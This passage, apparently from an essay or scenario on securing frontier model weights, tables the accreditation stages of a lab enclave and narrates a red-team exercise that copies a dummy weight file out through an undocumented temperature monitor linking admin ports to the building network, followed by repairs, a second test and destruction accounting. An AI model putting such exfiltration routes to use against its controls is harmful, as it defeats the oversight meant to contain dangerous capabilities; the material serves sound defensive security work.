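| 6 | Announced inspection | Four days of interviews and cable tracing; deletion of a dummy file | Two minor repairs |
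| 7–8 | Attack exercise | A 600-gigabyte file of random numbers; the attackers' own log | Failed |
| 9–10 | Repair and second exercise | New drawings; a test by a different team | Passed |
| 11–13 | Provisional grant | 90 days of logs from work on an open-weight model; one surprise visit | Passed |
| 14–25 | Full grant | Signed reports from the machines; matching file hash; two more surprise visits | One late inventory entry, repaired within a week |
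| 26 | Withdrawal | Invoices, destruction records, total of outgoing data, custodians' statements | Certificate of destruction |

The accreditor requires SL3 because the model could help a small group make a biological weapon and no open model is as capable. According to its drawings, Eastmoor goes beyond SL3 by disconnecting the enclave from all outside networks.

The attack team starts with a cooling technician's pass. In the cooling cabinet it finds a temperature monitor that a contractor installed after Eastmoor had finished the drawings. One cable connects the monitor to the ports that administrators use to control the servers, and another connects it to the building's ordinary network. Over 61 hours, from Friday evening to Monday morning, the team copies 40 gigabytes of the dummy file out through the monitor without anyone noticing. At that speed, about 1.5 megabits per second, it could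 have copied out the real model, stored at one bit per parameter, in under five days.

The inspectors had traced cables a month earlier but stopped at the cooling cabinet because the drawings showed nothing beyond it. Eastmoor blocks the control ports and replaces the monitor with a sensor that has no connection to the servers. Its security chief must now approve every device a contractor brings in. The assessors trace all the cables again, this time without the drawings. In the second exercise, a new team tries the cooling system and two other routes. The team gets nothing out and the staff discover it within 20 minutes, but the earlier failure has delayed Eastmoor by two months.

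The researchers finish their work during the 12-month grant, and Eastmoor doesn't apply for renewal. The enclave has 14 drives, but the invoices list 15. The missing drive failed in month 19, and the inspectors find it in the safe, where the rules required staff to keep it. They watch all 15 go through the shredder. The counter shows that 2.1 gigabytes left the enclave during the year, less than the 7.5 gigabytes that a copy would need at a tenth of a bit per parameter. The accreditor certifies that the drives and key devices were destroyed, but still counts Eastmoor's copy towards the cap.
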